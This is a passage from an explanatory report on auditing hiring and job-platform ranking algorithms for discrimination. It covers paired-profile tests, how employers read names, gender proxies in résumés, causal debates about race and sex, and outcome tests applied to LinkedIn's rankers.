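All 13 original estimates pointed to discrimination, but only six still did after the correction. Neumark and Rich conclude that the evidence of discrimination in hiring is less robust than it seems. But the other seven estimates failed for different reasons. The Pakistani gap hardly changed, and lost significance only because the standard error grew from 0.9 to 7.8. The Malaysian result would hold only if employers believed that Chinese applicants vary nine times as much as Malay ones, so it seems more likely that one of the method's assumptions failed there. The Belgian reversal is the clearest case in which the original finding may have depended on the quality of the résumés.

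All seven estimates from the four housing experiments held up. Neumark and Rich suggest that landlords mainly want to know whether a tenant can pay, which an application can show quite well, while employers have to guess at much more.

### Whether it is still discrimination

One reply is that two applicants sent the same résumé and only one got a call. Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, note that any difference in call rates is evidence of discrimination, whatever employers were thinking. On this view, the 9-point gap in the example isn't spurious, because employers used group membership to decide about an individual.

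US federal guidelines quoted by Neumark and Rich support the reply. They require employers to consider people "on the basis of individual capacities" rather than characteristics generally attributed to their group. Unpredictability seems to be such a characteristic, as does lower average ability. But Neumark and Rich knew of no legal writing that treated assumptions about how much a group's members vary as discriminatory.

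They also argue that the effect of spread would vanish if the résumés matched the real range of applicants instead of all having one standard quality. In the example, it does vanish if half of the résumés have a quality of 0 and half have 2, because the gaps cancel out, but it remains in a more selective market. If visible quality follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, employers would call about 24 percent of group A and 29 percent of group B, so real applicants would experience the difference too.

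The reply is therefore right on the narrower point that a paired test correctly shows employers treated these applicants differently. But the size and even the direction of the gap may not be the same for more or less qualified applicants. The correction tries to answer a separate question, whether employers rate members of one group lower.

### How far the objection reaches algorithms

A fixed scoring rule calculates a score from a profile, with no guess about the person's unseen reliability. An auditor therefore doesn't need Neumark's correction to attribute a consistent difference in scores to the name or gender field.

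Training can still build beliefs about spread into a model. In the example, a model that predicts average performance would score groups A and B equally. If it could identify the groups, a model that predicts the chance of passing the bar would give a weak profile 25 percent in group B and 16 percent in group A. A model trained on recruiters' past calls would learn the same pattern.

Cut-offs can also make the gap depend on the quality of the profiles. Suppose a ranker takes two points off every woman's score, and a profile needs 80 points to reach the first page. A woman whose profile would otherwise score 81 drops off the page. The penalty makes no difference to whether a profile that would score 95 or 60 appears there, because the first still clears the cut-off and the second would miss it anyway. An auditor who used only excellent or only poor profiles would therefore find no effect on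 who reaches the first page.

Interactions between gender and qualifications are harder to detect. If a model gives men five points for each year of experience and women four, a man and a woman who have just graduated get equal scores, but with ten years of experience each, their scores differ by ten points. The disability penalty that Wang, Shen and Thaler measured in language models with varied pairs depended on work experience, but *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that the gender bias in the *JobFair* tests stayed largely the same when researchers changed the résumés' content.

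Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, show that the choice of pass mark can change which group passes more often. They had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district on a scale of 1 to 5. With a pass mark of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. With a pass mark of 4, white applicants passed more often, and with a pass mark of 3 the rates were nearly equal. The margins of error were wide, and the comparisons did not adjust for differences between the applicants, which could explain the reversal.

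To remove differences in qualifications, Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each application, covering four racial groups and two genders. The eight models they tested generally gave women and minority candidates moderately higher scores than men and white candidates. The applications were real, so they covered a natural range of quality, which a single template lacks. But the result is an average over one district's applicants, and a pool with more candidates near the pass mark could produce a different gap in pass rates.

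*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) raises a similar concern about audits that compare real groups. A model may treat two groups alike in the test data but produce a gap when it is applied to people with a different mix of characteristics.

### Profiles that look like real people

Besides quality, test profiles can differ from real ones in how much detail they contain. Sparse profiles leave more room for guesses about the applicant. A name may matter much more when a profile has only three lines of work history than when it includes a portfolio, a licence and a test score, so a gap measured with short profiles may overstate the gap that applicants with full profiles face.

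Some profiles are common in one group and rare in the other. An employer may see nothing odd in a 25-year-old with three years' experience, but wonder what a 55-year-old with the same history has been doing. Neumark warns that employers are likely to make negative assumptions about such older applicants. Giving the older applicant 30 years of experience avoids this, but then the two applicants are no longer equally qualified. An auditor could test both versions and report the ranking gap for each.

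Changing the name on a profile can also make it contradict other details. Gaebler and colleagues removed references to husbands, wives and motherhood. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, because a women's college or a historically Black one could conflict with the gender or race suggested by the new name. These edits reduced contradictions, but they also removed details that a real ranker would read.

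Language models may recognise that a comparison is artificial. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) asked models to classify the prompts used in an audit. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 called openly paired profiles a fairness test every time, disguised pairs 48 percent of the time and single profiles 10 percent of the time. The model was answering a direct question, so this doesn't show that recognition changed its ratings. No model in the study showed a significant difference between Black and white candidates after correction for multiple tests, whether it rated profiles or ranked disguised ones. The ranking test was much less precise, with a margin of error nearly five times as wide for Sonnet 5.

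### Asking employers to rate invented candidates

Kessler and colleagues designed an experiment that measures employers' preferences at many levels of candidate quality without deceiving them. They recruited 72 employers who were hiring University of Pennsylvania graduates. Each employer rated 40 résumés they knew were invented, and in return received the résumés of ten real students chosen to match their ratings. Employers received nothing else for taking part, so careless ratings would have led to less useful matches.

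The researchers built the résumés from parts of real ones and used ten layouts. They randomly varied grades, subject, internships, skills and name. Employers rated how much they would like to hire each candidate, from 1 to 10, assuming the candidate would accept. They then rated how likely the candidate was to accept an offer.

A full grade point (for example, 4.0 instead of 3.0) raised interest by about 2.2 points on the scale, and a prestigious internship raised it by nearly 1. A summer job as a waiter or cashier added almost nothing. These effects could vary with candidate quality. Work experience added the most for candidates in the middle of the range, but an experiment that recorded only calls would have measured its value at a single point in that range.

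On average, employers showed no more interest in white men than in women or minority candidates. There was some evidence that employers hiring for science, engineering and mathematics jobs favoured white men over white women and minority men. Employers also thought white women were less likely than white men to accept an offer. Because calls depend on both an employer's interest and the expected chance of acceptance, an ordinary résumé test could find fewer calls for women even if employers liked them equally. LinkedIn's score has the same problem because it also depends on how likely candidates are expected to be to reply.

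The method has its own weaknesses. A rating isn't a hiring decision, and employers who know that researchers will see their answers may be more careful about race and gender. A repeat of the experiment at the University of Pittsburgh failed because many employers there needed particular degrees and immediately rejected large numbers of the invented candidates, so the qualities the researchers had varied made little difference. Any effect of a name would also have been hard to see. The experiment also measures recruiters, not ranking software. An equivalent test of software would record each profile's score, or its rank if the score is hidden, instead of only whether it reached the first page.

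### Designing the profiles

These problems suggest several rules for a paired-profile test of a job platform:

1. Draw the profiles from the range of people who actually appear in the search, and include some near the cut-off. Zhang and Kuhn's pairs with three and 13 years of experience are a start, but two levels can't show a gap that peaks in the middle.
2. Run a pilot to check that the chosen qualifications change the ranking. If a better degree has no effect, varying it reveals nothing about how the gap depends on quality.
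3. Check that each combination of age, experience and occupation occurs among real candidates in both groups. Where it is rare in one group, report those pairs separately.
4. Report the gap at each level of quality before averaging. The average should give each level the weight it has among real candidates. If 60 percent of them had a quality of 0 in the worked example, 30 percent had 1 and 10 percent had 2, group B's overall advantage would be about 5 points.
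5. Plan for a larger sample. With pairs split equally between two levels, detecting a difference between the two gaps takes about four times as many pairs as detecting an average gap of the same size.
6. When the test measures recruiters' decisions, report Neumark's estimate beside the uncorrected gap, with its margin of error. When it measures a ranker, repeat the analysis with several cut-offs, such as the top 10, 25 and 100 places.

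## What changing a name or a gender field isolates

An auditor who replaces Greg with Jamal on a résumé wants to change only the applicant's apparent race. But a first name also hints at social class, age, religion and family origin, and any of these may affect a recruiter's decision or a model's ranking. If Mohammed gets fewer calls than Thomas, the cause could be his ethnicity, his religion or a guess that he migrated recently.

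A name, a gender field and a pronoun are also different treatments. A ranker may use the gender field but not the name, or it may use the name from the CV text without having access to the field. Listing pronouns reveals a candidate's gender, but it may also suggest something about their age or politics, so an auditor should compare "she/her" with "he/him" rather than with a profile that lists no pronouns. Zhang and Kuhn changed the name and the gender field together on Chinese job boards. They could have separated the two by changing only the field on profiles with names that both men and women use.

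### How people read names

Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked 7,881 US crowd workers which race or ethnicity they associated with various names. Gaddis used New York birth records to select 80 first names given mostly by Black mothers and 80 given mostly by white mothers. Some respondents saw only the first name, and others also saw a surname.

| Black first names | Read as Black |
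|---|---|
| No surname | 75% |
| With a surname common among Black Americans | 83% |
| With a typically white surname | 67% |
| Quarter of names with the least educated mothers | 92% |
| Quarter of names with the most educated mothers | 60% |

The names DaQuan and Jabari have similar associations with race but different associations with class. About 92 percent of the children with each name had Black mothers, but only 13 percent of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 57 percent of those who chose Jabari.

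The names that signal race most clearly also tend to signal a less educated family. A gap measured with DaQuan may therefore include a penalty for class, while one measured with less recognisable names may be too small. Suppose employers call applicants they believe to be Black 5 percentage points less often, and never mistake a white name for a Black one. Names that 92 percent of employers recognise as Black would produce a gap of 4.6 points, and names that 60 percent recognise would produce a gap of 3 points. Recognition alone explains this difference, which an auditor could mistake for a class penalty. Dividing each gap by its recognition rate gives 5 points in both cases.

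Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* found little evidence that employers inferred social class from the names. This finding is reassuring for their experiment, but it doesn't cover other sets of names.

A weak signal can also hide discrimination entirely. Gaddis describes three experiments from about the same time on how employers value degrees from for-profit colleges. One found no racial discrimination, but it had signalled that applicants were Black by pairing generic or typically white first names with surnames common among Black people. In Gaddis's survey, 68 percent of respondents thought a person with a typically white first name and one of these surnames was white. Many employers in that experiment may therefore have thought they were comparing two white applicants.

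Using several names per group reduces another source of error, the choice of names. Suppose the effects of individual names vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one name per group, this variation alone gives the measured gap a standard error of about 2.8 points, and sending more résumés doesn't reduce it. With ten names per group, this error falls to 0.9 points. The auditor should choose names from families with different levels of education, survey people on how they read the names, and report results for each name. Even then, the test covers only people with such names. In New York between 1994 and 2012, only 19 percent of Black children received a name that Black mothers gave more often than white mothers did.

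Software may respond to names differently from people. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) collected 300,000 responses from small open-weight models that had to choose which of two first names best fitted a sentence. Gender had the largest effect, followed by age, popularity and race. All the models tended to choose women's names, while the effect of race was small and differed in direction between models. This task is very different from ranking applicants, but the results suggest that auditors should match men's and women's names on popularity and typical birth decade, since comparing Linda with Jayden, for example, would mix the effects of gender and age.

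### The gender that remains when the name is gone

Holding the rest of a profile fixed creates the opposite problem, because it removes the differences in wording, hobbies and career history through which a ranker may distinguish men from women. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) measured how much information about gender these differences contain, using 709,000 résumés with self-reported gender from applicants to eight US technology firms.

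To exclude obvious differences in occupation, researchers paired 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had the same type of degree and field of study, similar skills, and experience within two years of each other. They then trained models to guess each applicant's gender, progressively removing clues to it. The score in the table is the chance that a model rates a random woman's résumé as more likely to be a woman's than a random man's. Guessing would give 0.5.

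| Résumés and text removed | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All résumés, nothing removed | Word-based | 0.88 |
| Matched résumés, nothing removed | Word-based | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word-based | 0.78 |
| Also words such as "waitress", and hobbies | Word-based | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird | 0.82 |
| Also the 5,000 most revealing features | BigBird | 0.76 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing features | BigBird | 0.72 |
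| Also the 40,000 most revealing features | BigBird | 0.54 |

BigBird, a language model for long documents, recovered more about gender from the same text than the word-based model did. Even among people who applied for the same job, it scored 0.80 without names, gendered words or hobbies. Some of the remaining clues were obvious, such as "Wellesley", a women's college. Others were stylistic, such as "aggressively", which pointed to men, and "collaboratively", which pointed to women.

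The last three rows probably understate how much gender information remains, because Parasurama and Sedoc removed the features only from the test résumés and reused a model they had trained on fuller text. A model trained on the stripped résumés could have learned to use other clues. Parasurama and Sedoc also conclude that removing 5,000 features achieved "perfect gender obfuscation", but their results show a score of 0.76 at that point.

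Parasurama and Sedoc also trained a model to predict which applicants got a callback. They report that removing words to hide gender didn't make its predictions worse until the gender score fell to about 0.7. However, the model was trained on recruiters' past decisions. If those recruiters favoured men, some of the lost accuracy may have come from the model being less able to copy that preference.

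These results show that the information is available, but not that any particular ranker uses it. Parasurama and Sedoc cite one that reportedly did, a screening tool for which Amazon was criticized in 2018. It had learned from past hiring to rate men's résumés higher. The tool had no gender field, but it picked up on words that men used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

### What a null result can show

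Suppose a ranker ignores names but takes five points off any CV containing "collaboratively", a word that appears in 30 percent of women's CVs and 10 percent of men's. Women then score one point lower than men on average ((0.30 − 0.10) × 5). Swapping the names would show no gap, however many pairs were tested, because both copies in a pair contain the word or neither does.

If swaps across many names, occupations and levels of quality leave the ranks unchanged within a narrow margin, the ranker doesn't respond consistently to the name on profiles like those. The swaps don't test the effect of proxies elsewhere in the profile. They also provide little evidence about the gender field if the auditor changed only the name, or about race if few readers recognise the names as signals of race.

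An auditor can test some proxies by changing them along with the name. One version of a profile could mention a women's college and use the word "collaborated", while the other mentions a mixed college of similar standing and uses "led". But if the auditor also changes the years of experience, a platform can object that the two candidates are no longer equally qualified. The auditor needs a reason for changing some details and holding others fixed, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about what can justify that choice.

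### Perceived race as the cause

Many statisticians hold that something can be a cause only if an experiment could in principle change it. A person's race doesn't fit this rule well, because nobody can change it just before an employer reads an application, and it has already partly shaped much else about the person, such as schooling and work history.

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed a solution in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (2011). The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who criticises their approach in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), explains that they make the decision-maker the subject of the experiment and the applicant's perceived race the treatment. An experimenter can change the race an employer perceives by changing the applicant's name. Everything that happened before the employer perceived the applicant's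 race counts as background, so the experimenter can hold education and experience fixed.

Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that this depends on "a willingness to exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events". That seems reasonable for an employer who has never met the applicant, but it is less reasonable for a platform whose own earlier rankings helped shape the applicant's record.

The approach also assumes that it doesn't matter how the employer came to perceive the applicant's race. Gaddis's findings give reason to doubt this. If employers recognise both DaQuan and Jabari as Black but treat them differently, then being perceived as Black is not a single treatment in the experiment.

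### The objection that race and sex are not separable traits

Kohler-Hausmann argues that the whole approach misunderstands race. On a constructivist view, race is a social status that slavery, segregation and other institutions created, and its meaning includes the differences those institutions made in people's lives. Changing an applicant's race while holding everything else fixed therefore changes what the other facts mean.

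Kohler-Hausmann uses the example of a high school diploma. Many US cities have segregated and unequal schools, so an employer may read the same diploma differently on a Black applicant's résumé. The researcher could give the Black applicant a diploma from a mostly white school, choose an integrated school for both applicants, or add a test score. With each choice, the audit compares different people, and Kohler-Hausmann concludes that "there is no race-neutral way of proffering credentials".

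Kohler-Hausmann still accepts that audits can provide evidence of discrimination. She argues that they are persuasive because people widely agree that applicants with those credentials deserve equal treatment, whatever their race. In another example, a man and a woman apply for a job in identical skirts. They differ in more than their sex, because a skirt means something different on a man. Whether rejecting him is discrimination depends on what people think employers may fairly expect.

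Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise the same objection to causal diagrams. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that one cause can be changed without changing how the others work. A standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants were admitted. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. A causal analyst would hold department fixed and measure the remaining gap as the direct effect of sex.

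Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association between men and mathematics is part of what sex means in society, not a separate effect of it. They compare this to belief in the Pope's authority, which is part of what Catholicism is rather than a separate effect of it. If department choice is part of what sex means, then measuring an effect of sex with department held fixed doesn't settle whether admissions were fair.

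*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024) applies the argument to perception. An employer who reads an applicant as Black may at once form beliefs about the applicant's income or neighbourhood. A researcher who adjusts for those beliefs has decided that acting on them isn't discrimination. The paper says explicitly that empirical tests are neither impossible nor misguided, but that researchers must state and defend such decisions.

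### Two replies

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that audits change a signal of race and don't need to change race itself. A painting's authenticity affects its price, even though the value people put on authenticity is a social convention. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to measure this effect, but an experimenter can label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. Similarly, race can be a social status distinct from the names that signal it.

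Weinberger accepts that some cases depend on a moral choice. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. The employer would have kept a woman married to a man but fired a woman married to a woman. Which woman to compare him with depends on whether a rule against sex discrimination should cover sexual orientation.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) argues that Weinberger's reply concedes too little to the critics, because it works only if schooling and economic position are mere signals of race, which the critics deny. The paper instead models race as a summary of more detailed facts about a person, just as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. Changing an object from red to blue always means changing one particular shade to another, but this does not mean that colour has no effects.

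Their model has a condition that auditors can partly test. Different ways of changing the summary should have about the same effect. Replacing Greg with Jamal changes an applicant's likely race, and so does replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. If the two swaps produce very different gaps, no single number is "the effect of race". (Harvard is also more prestigious, so a fair test would need universities of similar standing.)

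Mossé and colleagues also distinguish deciding what counts as part of gender from deciding what an audit should hold constant, which critics tend to conflate. An auditor can regard clothing as part of gender and still dress both applicants in skirts to compare how an employer treats men and women who dress that way. But a null result shows an absence of discrimination only if no other comparison matters morally, which is a much stronger assumption.

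The critics seem right that choosing what to hold fixed is partly a moral decision. Those who replied to them mostly accept this but argue, rightly it seems, that the measurement is still meaningful. This is especially clear for software, where an auditor can change the gender field in a database, leave everything else the same, and see whether the rank changes.

### One candidate, two counterfactuals

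A name swap asks how the ranker would treat the same record under another name. Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva proposed in 2017, also changes the record. It requires that a person's score would have been the same if they had belonged to another group and everything that group membership influences had changed accordingly. For a woman:

distribution of her score as a woman, given her actual record = distribution of her score had she been a man, given the same evidence about her

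The calculation has three steps. First, the analyst uses the candidate's actual record to infer background factors that gender didn't influence, such as energy or talent. Next, the analyst sets gender to "man" in a causal model and recalculates everything that gender affects, including experience and wording. Finally, the ranker scores the new record.

Suppose the ranker is the one used earlier to illustrate causal diagrams, and Maria has eight years of experience and three matching keywords. In the model, a man with her background would have two more years of experience, one matching keyword for every two years, and neither penalty.

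| | Maria | Name changed only | Name and career changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of experience | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Matching keywords | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Reply prediction | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Feminine name | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 9 | 10 | 15 |

The gap is one point in the name swap and six in the second comparison. An intermediate version lets gender affect the score only through certain paths, and Phenomenal World (2019) describes how the analyst sorts paths into fair and unfair. If the analyst accepts experience as fair, Maria's counterpart keeps her eight years and has four keywords. He scores 12, so the gap is three points.

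The six-point figure is correct only if Maria lost exactly two years of experience because she is a woman. The data show only that women average two fewer years than men, which would also be true if half of them had lost four years and the other half none. If Maria lost none, her male counterpart would score 12 and the gap would be three points. If she lost four, he would have 12 years' experience and score 18, and the gap would be nine points. A career break on her profile would help to distinguish these cases, but the profile wouldn't show a promotion she never got.

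The analyst also has to assume that the diagram includes every important influence and that its arrows point the right way. The blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) makes this point about path-specific methods. The equations must also hold for careers that nobody lived, and the inferred talent must be independent of gender. Experiments can't check these assumptions directly, because no one has the same career once as a woman and once as a man. Maria might not even have entered the same occupation had she been a man.

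*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes using backtracking counterfactuals to avoid the modularity assumption. These keep the causal laws as they are and trace a difference back to different starting conditions. An analyst would still need a model of how starting conditions lead to careers, so Maria's missing years would be just as hard to estimate.

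### What the dispute changes in an audit

The dispute doesn't affect how a paired test works. The platform can still find out whether its software responds to a name or gender field by changing that field and running the ranker again.

When LinkedIn reordered its results to balance the sexes, changing a candidate's gender could change their rank. A paired test would have detected this, but it couldn't have shown whether the policy was unfair or amounted to discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann makes a similar point about university admissions, where people can agree that race changed an applicant's chances and still disagree about whether that was wrong.

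The dispute also affects which profiles an auditor should test. One pair could differ only in name. A second could also differ in wording, hobbies and college, but list the same jobs and skills. A third could include the career break or shorter work history that is more common among women. Bohren and colleagues did the equivalent for race with hiring managers. The auditor should report the three gaps separately and explain why the candidates in each pair deserve equal treatment. Equal treatment is easy to justify for the first pair and fairly easy for the second. For the third, the justification depends on evidence about how much the missing experience matters to the job.

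## Testing rankings against what happened to the candidates

An outcome test compares how well people from different groups did after someone chose or ranked them. The economist Gary Becker proposed it in 1957, and the standard example is lending. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be approving only exceptionally reliable Black applicants. The researcher doesn't need to know what the bank saw in each application. An auditor of a job platform can use the same test without deciding which parts of a profile count as qualifications, but has to choose an outcome to treat as success.

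Comparing group averages can suggest discrimination where there is none. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example from policing, where searches succeed less often for a group that officers search on weaker evidence. Suppose white drivers have either a 1 or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1 or a 50 percent chance. If officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10 percent, they find contraband in 75 percent of searches of white drivers and 50 percent of searches of Black drivers. The gap suggests that officers set a lower threshold for searching Black drivers, even though the threshold is the same for both groups. This problem, called inframarginality, arises because the threshold matters only for drivers close to it, and everyone searched here is far above it.

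### Comparing neighbours in a ranked list

Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, extended Becker's test to rankings. They call a ranker unbiased if it puts the candidates with the best expected outcomes first, whatever their group. Let *Y* be a candidate's outcome, for example 1 if a recruiter sends a message and 0 otherwise. For any place *a* above place *b*, an unbiased ranker must satisfy:

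average of (*Y* at place *a* − *Y* at place *b*) ≥ 0, for every combination of groups in the two places

In searches where a woman is ranked directly above a man, the women should therefore do at least as well, on average, as the men below them. The same must hold for men ranked directly above women.

Suppose the women did worse than the men ranked just below them. The ranker could have produced better lists by swapping every such pair, so it can't have been putting the candidates with the best expected outcomes first. This reasoning holds whatever information the ranker had. If it predicted in each search that the higher candidate would do at least as well, and its predictions were right on average, then the higher candidates must also do at least as well on average across all searches. So the auditor needs only each candidate's rank, group and outcome.

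A ranker can fail because hostility toward one group lowers that group's rankings, or because the ranker learned from data that understate the group's outcomes. Roth and colleagues treat both as the same kind of bias, a fixed amount subtracted from the group's expected outcomes.

The auditor needs to compare only neighbouring candidates, because if first place does at least as well as second, and second at least as well as third, then first does at least as well as third. In principle, the auditor should repeat the comparison for every pattern of men and women in the list, but a list of 30 has over a billion patterns. Roth and colleagues consider only the gender of the two candidates they are comparing, which may make the test a little less sensitive.

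### Correcting for position

Because of position bias, a candidate may do better simply by being placed higher. Suppose men directly above women succeed 12 percent of the time, and the women below them 10 percent. The ranking seems to pass. But if the higher place itself raises the chance of success by a quarter, the women would have succeeded 12.5 percent of the time there, and the ranking fails:

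12 − (1.25 × 10) = −0.5 percentage points

The result depends heavily on the size of the correction. With a boost of 15 percent instead of 25, the women would have reached only 11.5 percent and the ranking would pass. So the auditor needs a good estimate of the boost, ideally from an experiment in which the platform shows candidates in random order. *FairJob* (2024), which presents a dataset of online job ads, similarly recommends measuring ad performance only on banners that displayed the ads in random positions.

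Even with a known boost, the auditor needs about 60,000 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shortfall of half a percentage point at these success rates, assuming the outcomes in each pair are independent. A large platform can collect that many easily, but a single employer usually can't.

### The test on LinkedIn's job notifications

Roth and colleagues tried the method on InstaJobs, a LinkedIn algorithm that notified members about jobs they might want. It gave each member a score based on predictions of whether they would apply and whether the application would get a recruiter's attention. The score gave some weight to an application alone and more to one that got a recruiter's attention. Everyone above a certain score got a notification.

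InstaJobs didn't produce ranked lists, so the researchers made one for each of about 193,000 jobs by sorting the notified members by score. They kept up to 11 candidates per job, which gave ten comparisons between neighbouring places. Nobody saw these lists, so a candidate's place couldn't affect the outcome and no correction was necessary. The researchers also had the scores, so they could check whether the test gave the right answer.

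Men placed directly below women had better outcomes than those women at all ten positions, and the difference was statistically significant at eight. A joint test of the ten comparisons gave *p* = 0.00042. Men placed directly above women also did better than the women, as higher-ranked candidates should. The algorithm had therefore ranked men too low by its own standard. Men also had better outcomes than women with the same score, which confirmed this. LinkedIn has since retired this version of the algorithm.

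The validation shows that the test can find a real error without using the scores, but not that the men were better suited to the jobs. Applying counted toward the outcome, and women on LinkedIn applied less readily than men in 2018, although they more often got the jobs they applied for. If the outcome had been hiring, the gap might have been smaller or even reversed.

### How a biased ranking can pass

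In Becker's original test, inframarginality can cause false alarms. In the ranked version, it mostly makes the test miss bias, because the higher-ranked of two neighbouring candidates may really be much better. An invented platform, for example, has two equally common kinds of search, each with one man and one woman. The ranker starts from each candidate's true chance of success but subtracts two percentage points from every woman's.

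| | Man's chance | Woman's chance | Woman's score | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of search | 20% | 10% | 8 | Man |
| Second kind of search | 14% | 15% | 13 | Man |
| Average | 17% | 12.5% | | |

Because of the penalty, the woman loses first place in half of the searches. But the auditor sees only that men in first place succeed 17 percent of the time and women in second place 12.5 percent, so the ranking easily passes the test. Roth and colleagues prove that no other test could do better with the same data, because whenever the inequalities hold, some unbiased ranker could have produced the same places, groups and outcomes.

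The problem is smaller in long lists, where neighbours are more alike. If candidates' chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, neighbours differ by about 10 points on average in a list of nine, but by only 1 point in a list of 99.

An auditor with access to the scores can use a better test, described in *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta. The test compares only candidates from the same search whose scores are nearly equal, so their average outcomes should be about the same. In the example, this leaves only the second kind of search, where the scores are 14 and 13. The woman's chance of success is a point higher than the man's even though her score is lower, which reveals the penalty. Korevaar and colleagues demonstrated the method on film ratings. They found that documentaries were undervalued, and the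 gap nearly disappeared when they raised the documentaries' scores.

Another approach combines outcomes with selection rates. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, prove that if a group is selected less often and its selected members do better, the decision-maker must be holding that group to a higher standard. On a job platform, this pattern would appear if a smaller share of women than men reached the first page, and the women who did were more successful than the men who did.

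The proof assumes that as candidates' chances of success rise, the share of women among them either keeps rising or keeps falling. This assumption can fail when one group's chances are more spread out. In one of Gaebler and Goel's examples, a bank applies the same standard to everyone, yet one group gets fewer loans (38 percent versus 50) and repays them more often (67 percent versus 62). They found that the assumption held approximately in data on lending, law schools, bail and police stops. They did not check it for hiring, where Neumark's estimates suggest the spreads may differ between groups.

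### When the outcome reflects recruiters' preferences

Messages and interviews are recruiters' decisions, so in an outcome test that relies on them, recruiters' discrimination can look like a difference in merit. Suppose a platform correctly ranks candidates by their chance of doing the job well, and puts a woman with a 50 percent chance directly above a man with a 48 percent chance. Recruiters message only candidates who would do the job well, but they message 20 percent of those men and 15 percent of those women. The woman's chance of a message is then 7.5 percent and the man's is 9.6 percent. The test would wrongly show that the ranking is biased against men, and a platform that adjusted its ranking in response would move women down.

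Later outcomes are usually better evidence, but they can also reflect personal preference, because interviewers influence who is hired and managers rate performance. Work samples or error rates leave less room for preference, though few jobs produce comparable figures.

The choice of outcome also determines what the test checks. If a platform ranks candidates by expected replies and the auditor uses expected replies too, the test checks whether the platform applies its own goal evenly to men and women. If the auditor uses job performance instead, the ranking may fail simply because replies and job performance are different outcomes. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy make a related point in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*: both the definition of bias and the validity of a test depend on how closely the decisions are tied to the outcome. Reporting results for both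 outcomes would show whether a problem lies in the platform's predictions or in its goal.

### People who never got a chance

Auditors have no outcome to check for a candidate whom no recruiter saw. The InstaJobs test covered only people who had received a notification, so it couldn't show whether the algorithm had wrongly excluded anyone.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, faced this problem with applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company, where they knew only whether the people the company interviewed went on to be hired. They dealt with it in three ways:

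- They looked only at people the company had interviewed. Those whom their algorithms scored highly were much more likely to be hired, while the recruiters' preferences had almost no relationship with hiring.
- They estimated the missing outcomes from interviewed people with similar résumés. This assumes that recruiters had no other useful information, which is plausible here because they hadn't met the applicants.
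- They used the fact that the company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and that some screeners were stricter than others. The people whom strict screeners chose did no better than those whom lenient ones chose, so the screeners don't seem to have spotted qualities that the data missed.

The second method gave these estimates:

| Who chose the interviewees | Interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic interviewees |
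|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm that picked the best predicted candidates | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm that also favoured uncertain cases | 27% | 24.3% |

The second algorithm gave extra credit to applicants it had little evidence about, then learned from their outcomes. Both algorithms chose much better than the recruiters by this measure, but one selected nearly six times as large a share of Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews as the other. A ranker can therefore predict outcomes well among the people it selects and still overlook many good candidates from groups it rarely selects.

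The most reliable solution is to give some randomly chosen low-ranked candidates a chance, much like the exploratory sessions that LinkedIn's fairness framework proposes. Sarah Bana, an economist who studies hiring algorithms, told HR Dive that employers should ideally let a random subset of applicants through the first stage "and see how they fare". This takes recruiters some time, but without it neither they nor the platform can learn how good the rejected candidates were.

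### LinkedIn's predictive parity checks

LinkedIn's own standard is predictive parity, which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group:

average outcome of women with score *s* = average outcome of men with score *s*, for every *s*

If 24 percent of women with a score of 0.20 succeed, compared with 20 percent of men with that score, the model is underestimating women. This check requires the scores, while the test by Roth and colleagues requires only the ranking order, but it can detect errors too small to put neighbouring candidates in the wrong order on average.

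Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues report that LinkedIn found such an error in People Also Viewed, a feature that recommends profiles similar to the one a member is looking at. Women went on to form more connections than men with the same score, so the model had been scoring women too low. This is the opposite of the InstaJobs result, so auditors probably shouldn't assume that one product's bias will carry over to another.

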